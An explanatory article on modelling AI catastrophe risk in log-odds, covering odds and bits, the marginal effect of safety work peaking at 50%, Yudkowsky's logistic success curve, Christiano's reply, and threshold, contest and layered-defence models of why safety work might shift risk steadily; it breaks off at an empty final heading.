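# Log-odds models of AI catastrophe risk and where extra safety effort counts most

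## What does it mean to shift the log-odds of an AI catastrophe?

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence often express the danger as a single number, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. This probability, written p, is called the risk estimate or, informally, p(doom). Some people use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Under any of these definitions, 1 − p is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, or "survival" for short.

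Safety work is whatever people do to lower p, the probability of an AI catastrophe, including technical research on controlling AI systems, regulation, treaties and persuasion. People who fund this work or make a career of it want to know how much it lowers p, and the answer depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Percentage points are the obvious scale, but some people in AI safety prefer the log-odds, which statisticians have long used.

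### Odds, log-odds and bits

The odds of catastrophe are the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of survival, p/(1 − p). A risk estimate of 90% gives odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, and an estimate of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9. The odds scale is lopsided, because probabilities below 50% give odds between 0 and 1, while those above 50% give odds from 1 to infinity. Taking the logarithm makes the scale symmetric around 50%, where the log-odds are zero. Log-odds are negative below 50% and positive above it, with no limit in either direction, and the log-odds of 90% are as far above zero as those of 10% are below it.

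Log-odds can use any base of logarithm. Mathematicians favour the natural logarithm because it simplifies their formulas. With base 2, the unit is the bit, and a change of one bit doubles or halves the odds (about 0.69 in natural units). Work that lowers the odds of catastrophe from 8:1 to 4:1 removes one bit, and so does work that lowers them from 1:4 to 1:8.

| Risk estimate (p) | Odds of catastrophe | Log-odds (natural) | Log-odds (bits) |
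|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | −6.63 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | −3.17 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 3.17 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 6.63 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 9.96 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability by less than one percentage point but the log-odds by 3.3 bits, slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, describes this as a stretching of the scale near zero and one. In natural-log units, risks from 0.7% to 99.3% fit between −5 and 5, and the rest of the infinite line covers only the probabilities closer to zero or one.

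### One change, several sizes

Reducing the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 1% and reducing it from 99% to 90% are equally large achievements by some measures but not by others.

| Measure | From 10% to 1% | From 99% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in p | 9 percentage points | 9 percentage points |
| Odds of catastrophe | 1 to 9 becomes 1 to 99, an elevenfold cut | 99 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, an elevenfold cut |
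| Fall in log-odds | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits |
| Risk relative to before | a tenfold cut | a cut of one eleventh |
| Chance of survival | 90% becomes 99%, a rise of one tenth | 1% becomes 10%, a tenfold rise |

The two changes, cutting the probability of catastrophe p from 10% to 1% and from 99% to 90%, come from the discussion under a forum post, *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*. One participant said that both multiply the expected value of the future by ten, but only the second does. Suppose the future is worth V if humanity survives and nothing if it does not, so that its expected value is (1 − p)V. The first change raises this from 0.90V to 0.99V, a 10% increase, and the second raises it from 0.01V to 0.10V, a tenfold increase. Both add 0.09V, and this gain is what matters to someone deciding where to put money.

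The two changes are also the same size in bits, but this is partly luck, because they happen to be mirror images of each other around 50%. A fall from 50% to 41% is also nine points, but only about half a bit.

Careless wording about whether a change in risk is relative or absolute can greatly alter an estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because, if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since a thousandth of the world's population is about eight million people. If it meant a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the figure would be nearer eight hundred thousand. On the first reading, the expected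 number of lives saved is the same whether the initial risk p is 5% or 95%.

All of this treats AI as a single risk that humanity either survives or does not. Howes shows that changing this assumption can reverse which reductions in risk are worth more. If humanity faces the risk once and survival has a fixed value, halving a risk of 50% is worth fifty times as much as halving a risk of 1%. But if humanity faces an extinction risk of p every year, indefinitely, expected survival is 1/p years, so halving a 50% risk adds two years while halving a 1% risk adds a hundred. The single-risk assumption fits the usual discussion of p(doom), in which the transition to advanced AI happens once.

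### How large the risk is, and how far anyone can change it

A high risk estimate does not by itself make safety work worthwhile, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. In the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomically large benefit in return for your wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but the benefit is so vast that a naive expected-value calculation favours paying. Critics sometimes say that working on AI safety is like paying the mugger. People concerned about AI often answer that the comparison fails because the probability of catastrophe is not tiny, and Thornley disputes this answer.

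Thornley's post uses a thought experiment to show what is wrong with that answer. God will toss a coin at the end of time, and everyone will go to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for the victim's wallet. The victim thinks the chance that he can do it is one in "a bajillion", and the stranger replies that this is no mugging, since the probability of hell is 50%. The relevant probability is that handing over the wallet changes where people end up. That probability is minute however the coin is weighted, so the 50% figure is correct but irrelevant.

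Thornley nevertheless thinks that individuals have a high enough chance of averting an AI catastrophe. He argues that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This gives little support for a numerical estimate of that chance, because being able to reach these leaders through acquaintances is only weak evidence that they would act differently.

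One commenter on the post replies that people usually bring up the high risk when arguing about what society or the US government should do, where it is reasonable to assume that strong action would help. Thornley agrees about governments but says that for individuals, the step from "the risk is high" to "I can reduce it" is too doubtful to leave unstated. Another commenter points out that many tiny contributions may add up to a large reduction, which would be lost if everyone declined to contribute because their own part was tiny.

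That reply is sound, but the sum of many contributions determines only their average. Suppose a thousand researchers would together reduce the risk from 60% to 20%, an average of 0.04 percentage points each. One more researcher might reduce it by a tenth of that, because others have already taken the most promising problems, or by much more, if they bring the one skill the field lacks. The marginal effect is the change in p from a little more work, given all the work already expected. A donor with one more grant to make has to estimate the marginal effect, and neither p nor the average effect determines it.

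### What people currently estimate

Published risk estimates cover nearly the whole range from zero to one. Axios lists estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist; around 20% from Elon Musk; 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) compares this with forecasts from a project that uses AI systems as forecasters, which give less than a 5% chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and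 June 2026 about the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median estimate of around 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment before the discussion began. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%.

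Yampolskiy's estimate and the lower end of Hinton's range are more than sixteen bits apart, but that gap is not very precise. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess, and people can hardly tell a "gut feeling" of 99.99% from one of 99%, though the two differ by nearly seven bits. The estimates also cover different outcomes and time periods. A catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without being existential, and humanity could be permanently disempowered without anyone dying. The deadlines range from ten years to the end of the century, and some estimates have no deadline.

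Estimates also differ in how much safety work they take for granted, which matters particularly for judging the effect of extra work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the expected response of institutions among the assumptions that affect estimates most. The Harvard organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question they borrowed from the 2023 survey, which encourages people to imagine AI development with little standing in its way (though the audience was also self-selected). Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, by contrast, included future safety work in their estimates. They doubted that deaths would reach a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules.

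Two people with the same beliefs can report very different probabilities of catastrophe, depending on whether they count the safety work that others will do anyway. Suppose both believe that the odds of catastrophe would be 32 to 1 without any safety work, and that the expected work will halve those odds ten times, to 1 to 32. If one reports the risk without that work and the other reports the risk with it, their figures will be 97% and 3%. Someone considering an additional grant needs the 3% figure, because the grant would add to what others will do. On these numbers, halving the odds once more would reduce the risk to about 1.5%.

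### The log-odds model and the funder's problem

The example assumed that each piece of work halves the odds, whether it comes early or late. The log-odds model assumes more generally that a given amount of safety work lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount whatever the current probability p. The reduction per unit of work is the problem's tractability, written β. If a unit of work lowers the log-odds by one bit, which halves the odds, it takes a risk of 50% down to 33%, 99% down to 98%, or 1% down to 0.5%. The probability falls most in the first case because the marginal effect of work is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at 50%.

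The log-odds model assumes that work produces bits at a steady rate. This is a claim about what work achieves, and it is easy to confuse with a claim about what is worth having. Howes looks for a scale of extinction risk on which equal reductions deserve equal spending, and admits that he has no good case for using log-odds. The model does not need such a case, because a funder can accept its assumption and still care only about the probability of survival. A funder who valued bits for their own sake would pay as much to cut the risk from 99% to 98%, a drop of one percentage point, as from 50% to 33%, a drop of seventeen.

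The forum post that prompted the tenfold slip argued that once p exceeds 1%, finding out where it lies between 1% and 99% changes priorities very little. Someone who sets priorities professionally disagreed, and would have preferred robust, widely credible estimates to billions of dollars for risk reduction. On the log-odds model, where p lies in that range does matter, because the same bit of work raises the chance of survival about seventeen times as much at 50% as at 99%. Funders have other uses for their money, so they apply a funding bar, which is the good per dollar that a grant must promise to beat the best alternative. A grant may clear the bar for someone who thinks catastrophe about as likely as not and fail it for someone who thinks catastrophe nearly certain, even if they agree on how much work the grant would accomplish. The funder therefore has to estimate what p will be after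 all the work that others will do, and judge whether another bit would lower it enough to justify the grant.

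## Why would the same work change the probability most near fifty percent?

In an earlier example, ten successive halvings of the odds reduced the risk of catastrophe from 97% to 3%. On the log-odds model, each halving takes the same amount of work, but some lower the probability much more than others. The first, from 32 to 1 down to 16 to 1, lowers it by 2.9 percentage points. The next three lower it by 5.2, 8.9 and 13.3 points. The fifth and sixth, on either side of even odds, lower it by 16.7 points each. The reductions then shrink in reverse order, back to 2.9 points for the tenth halving. The middle four halvings account for almost two-thirds of the total reduction.

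### Deriving the marginal effect

Suppose a small piece of work lowers p by a small amount d. Catastrophe and survival must add up to one, so the chance of survival rises by the same d. The odds, p/(1 − p), now fall for two reasons: the top of the fraction shrinks by a proportion d/p, and the bottom grows by a proportion d/(1 − p). For small changes these proportions simply add, so the odds fall by a proportion of about

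d/p + d/(1 − p) = d/[p(1 − p)]

A small proportional fall in the odds is also a fall of the same size in the natural log-odds. Cutting the odds by 1%, for example, lowers the log-odds by about 0.01. The log-odds model fixes this fall at β per unit of work. Setting d/[p(1 − p)] equal to β and solving for d gives

d = β · p(1 − p)

Calculus gives the same result faster. The derivative of the log-odds, ln p − ln(1 − p), with respect to p is 1/[p(1 − p)], so the change in p per unit of log-odds is the reciprocal, p(1 − p). This requires β to be in natural-log units. Multiplying by 0.69 converts a β measured in bits.

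Statisticians have long used this formula in logistic regression, their standard method for estimating how some factor changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Each unit of the factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. In *Logistic Regression*, a primer for social scientists, Pampel gives the marginal effect as the factor's coefficient times P(1 − P) and notes that it is largest when P is 0.5.

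A unit of work lowers the probability of catastrophe, p, by roughly βp(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. When catastrophe is unlikely, 1 − p is close to one, so the fall is roughly βp, a fixed share of a small risk. When catastrophe is nearly certain, p is close to one, so the fall is roughly β(1 − p), a fixed share of a small chance of survival. With β at 0.1, a unit of work lowers a 1% risk to about 0.9%, a 99% risk to about 98.9%, and a 50% risk to about 47.5%.

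Pampel explains the pattern by noting that a probability has a floor and a ceiling. An extra $10,000 a year makes little difference to whether a household owns its home if it had no income before, because it still cannot afford one. The same raise matters little to a household on $200,000, which very probably owns a home already. Going from $40,000 to $50,000 may be enough for a household to buy one. The floor and ceiling are a good reason to expect some S-shaped curve, but they do not by themselves put its steepest point at 50%. Many curves have that shape, and Pampel says that the log-odds version became popular because it is simple and has convenient properties.

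### How fast the effect falls away from 50%

| Risk estimate (p) | p(1 − p) | Marginal effect compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | the same |
| 40% or 60% | 0.24 | 1.04 times smaller |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 1.2 times smaller |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 times smaller |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 times smaller |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 25 times smaller |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | about 0.001 | 250 times smaller |

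The marginal effect changes little across the middle of the range. It stays above half its peak for any risk estimate between about 15% and 85%, so two people who put the risk at 30% and 70% would nearly agree on the value of a little more work, despite their sharp disagreement about the future. The effect varies by only a factor of two across Amodei's range of 10% to 25%.

The effect of extra work drops steeply as the probability of catastrophe approaches 0% or 100%. Near either end, the effect is roughly proportional to the probability of the less likely outcome, so dividing that probability by ten divides the marginal effect by nearly ten. Raising a risk estimate from 99% to 99.99% therefore makes extra work about a hundred times less useful in the model. This is awkward, because the model is most sensitive to the risk estimate in the ranges where people have the least idea what their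 own estimate is.

Since p(1 − p) peaks at a quarter, a unit of work can never lower the probability by more than β/4, whatever the starting risk. Gelman and Hill's textbook chapter *Logistic regression* calls this the "divide by 4 rule". Its example is the 1992 US presidential election, where each step up a five-point income scale added 0.33 to a voter's log-odds of preferring George Bush to Bill Clinton, and therefore at most about 8 percentage points to the probability. Similarly, a grant that lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.01 cannot lower p by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A funder that requires a larger reduction can turn the grant down without first deciding how likely catastrophe is.

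### What one bit buys

The formula β · p(1 − p) is exact only for very small amounts of work, because the slope changes as p falls. For a whole bit of work, which halves the odds, the exact fall in p is p(1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Risk before | Risk after one bit of work | Fall in p (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
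| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

The slopes at 10% and 90% are equal, but a full bit of work lowers the risk nearly twice as much from 90% as from 10%. This is because the slope gets steeper as p falls from 90% towards the middle, and flatter as p falls below 10%. For the same reason, a one-bit project lowers the risk most when it starts at about 59% and ends at about 41%, since p then stays near 50%, where the slope is steepest.

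The value of one project also depends on what other people are doing, because the effects of different projects add up in bits but not in percentage points. Pampel makes the same observation about smoking. So few people with twenty years of education smoke that being a man or a woman can make little difference among them. Suppose a pessimist believes that the risk is 90%, and that a project would remove one bit. If another team removes a bit first, the project becomes more valuable on this model, taking the risk from 81.8% to 69.2%, a fall of 12.6 points instead of 8.2. For an optimist who starts from 10%, the other team's work makes the project less valuable, because the second bit lowers the risk by 2.6 points and the first lowered it by 4.7.

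### Drones and the logistic success curve

The argument came into AI safety through *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a start-up building drones that will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, sees no need to worry about people tricking the drones into handing out money. Amber wants Coral, a computer security expert, to advise him, and says that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

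Coral answers that hard work multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. The odds against Topaz are something like 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might make his chances five times better, which brings the odds to 200,000 to 1, but his probability of success still rounds to 0.0%. Coral says a project with a 15% chance of success would be on the part of the curve where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

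The contrast is even larger when both projects get the same help. If the odds improve fivefold, or by 2.3 bits, Topaz gains four chances in a million, while the project that starts at 15% rises to 47%, a gain about eighty thousand times as large. To gain the ten percentage points that Amber hoped for, Topaz would need his odds to improve more than a hundred-thousandfold, or by nearly seventeen bits.

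Coral's only evidence for the curve is a remark that success often follows one, and the starting odds are invented for the story. The verdict that Topaz is a lost cause depends heavily on those odds. If his chance of success were 1%, the same advice would raise it to 4.8%, which might well be worth an afternoon of Coral's time for a product that could help or harm whole economies. Amber and Coral could therefore agree about the curve but disagree about Topaz because they estimate his starting odds differently.

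Amber's last resort is to assume that Coral is wrong, on the grounds that any victory would have to come in a world where that is so. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime. Done repeatedly, it is ruinous, because the unlikely assumptions multiply: after three of them, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, Amber would be planning for a world with a probability of one in a thousand. (Giving the easier worlds some weight, in proportion to their probability, is a different and more respectable procedure.)

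The curve also applies to damage. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral warns that a well-funded competitor might make Topaz rush and cut his chances by a factor of ten, though again they would round to 0.0% both before and after. This matters for AI because safety work can backfire. A commenter on Thornley's post objects that small chances of averting catastrophe come with small chances of causing it. On the log-odds model, a small mistake lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe most when that probability is near 50%, which is also where a small success raises it most.

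Larger mistakes and successes don't cancel as fully. Suppose a project is equally likely to halve or double the odds of catastrophe. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% would end up at 5.3% or 18.2%, an average of 11.7%, so the project makes things worse. Someone who puts it at 90% would end up at 81.8% or 94.7%, an average of 88.3%, and should take the project on.

### How much the work helps, and how doomed we are anyway

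By 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of survival was near the bottom of the curve. He proposed judging safety projects by how much they raised the log-odds of survival, and wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed closer to 50%, where the curve was steeper. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with a much lower risk estimate, disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked using log-odds as the unit. He thought people with very different views of the danger would find it easier to agree that something removes one bit of risk than that it cuts the risk in half.

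Christiano illustrated this with a hypothetical research success. He supposed that he put the risk at 20% and Yudkowsky put it at 99%, and that researchers then made a spectacular advance on a problem both men considered important, explaining what an AI system knows in terms people can understand. Christiano's estimate might then fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%.

Measured in bits, the reduction in risk is nearly the same size for Christiano and Yudkowsky. The odds fall by a factor of 2.25 (1.2 bits) for Christiano and 2.02 (1.0 bits) for Yudkowsky. Christiano described the changes as cutting the risk in half and cutting it by about 1%, which makes the first look fifty times as large as the second. In percentage points, which a funder counts, it is ten times as large.

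Christiano concluded that people were arguing about two separate things: how much a piece of work helps to solve the problem, which corresponds to β, and how doomed we are regardless of that help, which corresponds to p(1 − p). He thought the real disagreement was about the second.

Another participant in the discussion compared the situation to opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 provides 3.3 bits of progress, however many dials there are. If the lock has three dials, a random guess now works one time in a hundred instead of one in a thousand. If it has ten, the chance rises from one in ten billion to one in a billion, which is still too low to make guessing worthwhile. The comparison works only while the lock is far from open, because learning the final digit turns a one-in-ten chance into certainty, which no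 finite number of bits of log-odds can do.

In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the safety field stops growing and produces no surprising insights. He therefore thinks humanity is in a zone where things could go many different ways and "marginal effort is most valuable". This can hold even if the risk is far from 50%. At a 90% risk, a little extra work lowers the probability of catastrophe by over a third as much as it would at 50%, and by nine times as much as it would at 99%.

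Karnofsky argues that if we are on the steep middle part of the curve, duller work such as setting standards, improving security and earning a good reputation with regulators helps alongside brilliant research. People who think only a miracle can save us, he says, tend to believe that nothing matters except buying time for it and finding brilliant researchers who might produce it.

Christiano's division is useful, but the two questions are hard to separate in practice, because the reasons people give for pessimism are often also reasons to think the work achieves little. Coral expects Topaz to fail because he cannot see the danger, and expects advice to be wasted on him for the same reason. Yudkowsky, in the piece Christiano was answering, gave Christiano's own research plans no chance of working in time, which is a disagreement about β. Two people may agree on the value of an imaginary breakthrough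 that they stipulate to be a great success, and still disagree by several bits about the research actually proposed for funding.

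## What would make safety work shift the log-odds by a steady amount?

The log-odds model assumes that each unit of safety work lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same number of bits. Whether this is true depends on how research, luck and competition lead to safe or unsafe AI, not on the mathematics of logarithms. Forum discussions contain a few suggestions about why the effect might be constant, none longer than a paragraph. Economists who study wars and lobbying have worked out similar models in far more detail.

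### Research that has to be good enough

The most direct argument for the model comes from a short reply to Christiano in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2022 piece. Suppose humanity avoids catastrophe only if safety research reaches some level of quality. Nobody knows in advance how good the research will be, but more work raises its expected quality. If the actual quality varies around that expectation according to a logistic distribution (similar to a normal distribution, but with heavier tails), then each extra unit of expected quality lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount, wherever the threshold lies.

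The reply does not show the steps, but they are short. Call the threshold T, the expected quality m and the spread of the luck s. Catastrophe follows if the quality achieved falls below T, and for a logistic distribution the probability of that is

p = 1/(1 + e^((m − T)/s))

Dividing p by 1 − p gives odds of e^((T − m)/s), so the log-odds are

ln[p/(1 − p)] = (T − m)/s

Raising m by one unit lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 1/s. The threshold T affects how likely catastrophe is to begin with, but not how much the work lowers the log-odds. Christiano similarly separates how much a piece of work helps from how doomed we are anyway.

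The spread s does affect the answer, however. Suppose two people both put the risk at 90% and agree that a project will raise research quality by one unit. One thinks s is 1, and so expects the project to lower the risk to 77%. The other thinks luck matters more and that s is 2, and so expects it to lower the risk only to 84.5%. They agree about p and the quality of the work but disagree about β.

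Statisticians call this set-up a latent-variable model, and O'Reilly's *Probit and Complementary Log-Log Models*, an extract from a textbook on logistic regression, uses it to introduce several curves. Some safety researchers think about the problem in a similar way. The forum post *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates how much work it will take to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend, and how much of that work people have done. It then asks whether they will finish in time and answers "Very likely not".

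### What normal luck does to the extremes

The reply to Christiano gives no reason why the luck should follow a logistic distribution. When many small, independent influences add up, their total tends towards a normal distribution. *Binary Outcome Link Functions* uses this to explain why a normal curve suits hearing tests, since the faintest tone a person can detect depends on many small biological factors. The quality of safety research also depends on many people, ideas and decisions, so it seems at least as natural to assume that the luck is normally distributed.

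The choice hardly matters in the middle of the range but matters a good deal at the ends. In the table, both kinds of luck have the same standard deviation, and work raises expected quality by one standard deviation.

| Expected quality below the threshold by | Risk, logistic luck | Risk, normal luck | Bits removed, logistic luck | Bits removed, normal luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 86.0% | 84.1% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
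| 2 standard deviations | 97.4% | 97.7% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.6% | 99.87% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 4 standard deviations | 99.93% | 99.997% | 2.6 | 5.4 |

If luck follows a normal distribution, the same improvement in research removes more bits the worse the situation is. The tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster, so moving the average towards the threshold multiplies a tiny chance of survival by a larger factor. The marginal effect still peaks at 50%, but it falls less steeply than in the log-odds model. At a risk of 99%, it is 15 times smaller than at the peak, compared with 25 times smaller in the log-odds model. At 99.9%, it is about 120 times smaller, compared with 250. A pessimist who believes luck is normally distributed therefore has somewhat more reason to keep working than the log-odds model implies.

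Logistic luck can be derived from something more basic. *Contest Functions*, a review of models of competition by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, explains that a logistic curve results from comparing two performances that each have "extreme value" noise, the distribution that the largest of many random quantities tends to follow. The log-odds model would then fit if the success of safety research depended on its single best idea, the threshold depended on the single worst obstacle, and both were about equally unpredictable. That is a possible account of research, but a rather special one, and the threshold argument as originally proposed did not include it.

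Data are unlikely to settle which kind of luck is right. Jia and colleagues describe a 1965 comparison in which normal noise predicted better on three data sets, and a 1966 comparison in which logistic noise predicted better on all six. A 1983 survey concluded that telling the two apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. The problem is harder for existential catastrophe, which can happen only once, whereas those researchers could observe the same kind of choice or competition many times.

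### Safety against capabilities

People often describe AI as a race between safety work and capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Economists model such contests with contest success functions, which convert two sides' efforts into each side's probability of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of these functions. The odds depend on one side's effort divided by the other's in the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock introduced, and on one side's effort minus the other's in the difference form.

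Write S for the effort that goes into safety and C for the effort that goes into capabilities, and treat catastrophe as a win for capabilities. The log-odds of catastrophe are then

ratio form: m · ln(C/S)

difference form: k · (C − S)

where m and k measure how decisive an advantage in effort is. The difference form is the log-odds model with a constant β. In the ratio form, log-odds respond to the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of the safety field removes the same number of bits. The table sets m at 1 and chooses k so that a hundred safety researchers are worth one bit.

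| Change | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| Safety grows from 100 to 200 researchers | removes 1 bit | removes 1 bit |
| Safety grows from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers | removes 1 bit | removes 10 bits |
| Safety and capabilities both double, starting from a 90% risk | risk stays at 90% | risk rises to 98.8% |
| Nobody works on safety | catastrophe is certain | catastrophe is likely, but not certain |

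Ten bits is a thousandfold cut in the odds, and it is hard to believe that any field could achieve that just by doubling. The ratio form looks more sensible here, because researchers usually tackle the most promising problems first. But under this form, β shrinks as the field grows. A hundred extra researchers remove a whole bit when the field has a hundred people, and only 0.14 bits when it has a thousand. A funder can still use the log-odds model to judge one more grant if β is estimated for the field's present size. Under the ratio form, the peak at 50% applies to each doubling of the field. Per researcher, returns diminish throughout when m is 1, so the first few people count most even if catastrophe is almost certain.

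In the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything, however little its opponent spends. Hirshleifer objected that in real wars a country that surrenders usually keeps something. Anyone who thinks advanced AI might turn out safe without special effort has to reject the simple ratio form for the same reason. Adding a constant to the safety side, to represent luck or an easy problem, would fix this, and Jia and colleagues mention a variant of this kind.

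Hirshleifer based his case for the difference form on warfare, where an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. He thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited conditions with refuges, poor information and tired victors. It isn't obvious how any of this applies to research. Ewerhart and Sun's *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* explains more generally that luck multiplies effort in the ratio form and adds to it in the difference form, and that either may be plausible. If luck in research means whole research programmes succeeding or failing, it probably grows with the amount of research, which favours the ratio form.

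Models of invention also support it. Jia and colleagues report a result by Baye and Hoppe about firms competing for a patent, where each experiment is an independent attempt and the firm with the best idea wins. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the experiments. This is the ratio form with m equal to 1. Baye and Hoppe found a similar result for races in which the first firm to make a discovery wins.

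The race version is the most literal reading of "safety against capabilities". Suppose that in any short period, the arrival of dangerous AI is twice as likely as the arrival of a solution to the safety problem, and that whichever arrives first decides the outcome. The odds of catastrophe are then 2 to 1. Doubling the rate of safety progress makes them even, lowering the risk from 67% to 50%, and doubling it again lowers the risk to 33%. The main weakness of this version is that it assumes constant rates, which implies that a field with twenty years of results is no closer to a solution than one that has just started.

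Safety and capabilities may also not be opponents at all. In several economic models of AI development, the contest is between developers competing to be first. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the ratio form to determine who wins, and gives each winner a separate probability of avoiding disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a logistic curve for the contest between two countries, then assumes that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, however narrow the victory.

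In models like these, even if helping a careful developer shifts its log-odds of winning by a steady amount, it does not shift the log-odds of catastrophe by a steady amount. Suppose a careful lab would bring a 5% risk of catastrophe if it won, a careless lab would bring a 50% risk, and the two are equally likely to win. The overall risk is then 27.5%. Doubling the careful lab's odds of winning lowers it to 20%, but no amount of further help can bring it below 5%. Political campaigns for AI regulation are also contests and have the same limitation, because winning one lowers the risk but seldom eliminates it.

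*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) most clearly separates the competition between labs from the risk of catastrophe. Labs compete for a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, so no lab wants capabilities to win a contest of "safety against capabilities". Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the rate of catastrophes. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage of development by 64%.

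This comes close to a steady shift in log-odds only when the risk is small. Suppose the labs already had that extra year's knowledge at the start. By Gan's formula, a risk of 1% would fall to about 0.36%, a loss of 1.5 bits, but a risk of 75% would fall to 39%, a loss of 2.2 bits, and a risk of 99% would fall to 81%, a loss of 4.6 bits. (A curve like this has its steepest point somewhere other than 50%.)

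Gan's model also drops the difference form's assumption that removing a unit of capabilities effort has the same effect as adding a unit of safety effort. In Gan's example, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% in every racing lab lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%, or by 1.4 bits. A rule that slows capabilities research in every lab lowers it from 75% to 4.1%, or by 6.1 bits, largely because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous stage. These figures depend on assumptions that Gan does not present as estimates, but the mechanism is plausible, and a model that simply subtracts one effort from the other can't represent it.

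### Locks and layers

The combination lock argument described earlier needs neither luck nor an opponent. Each digit learned makes a random guess at the remaining digits exactly ten times more likely to work. But this shifts the logarithm of the *probability* of success by a steady amount, while the log-odds model needs a steady shift in the logarithm of the *odds*.

| Unknown digits | Chance of opening the lock | Odds of success improve by a factor of | Bits |
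|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10.01 | 3.32 |
| From 3 to 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10.09 | 3.33 |
| From 2 to 1 | 1% to 10% | 11 | 3.46 |
| From 1 to 0 | 10% to 100% | infinity | infinity |

The logarithm of the probability of success and the logarithm of the odds are nearly equal when success is unlikely, because the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, which is then close to one. So if making AI safe means solving several separate problems, all of them essential, the lock example supports the log-odds model only for pessimists. It also gives no reason to expect extra effort to count most at 50%, since the last digit adds more to the chance of success than all the earlier ones together.

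Howes' discussion of defence in layers is the optimist's mirror image of the lock. A disaster causes extinction only if it starts, spreads, and then kills the survivors, so the probability of extinction is the product of three probabilities, and halving any one of them halves the product. Howes shows that the log-odds of extinction are close to the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, but only when extinction is unlikely. Halving a risk of 1% removes almost exactly one bit from the log-odds, while halving a risk of 90% takes the odds from 9 to 1 down to 9 to 11, which removes 3.5 bits.

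Steady bits have a plausible mechanism near each end of the scale: the lock, where humanity survives only if everything goes right, and the layers, where it perishes only if everything goes wrong. Neither mechanism supports a steady shift around 50%, yet the log-odds model's most important claim is that work counts most there.

### A convenient curve and a common unit

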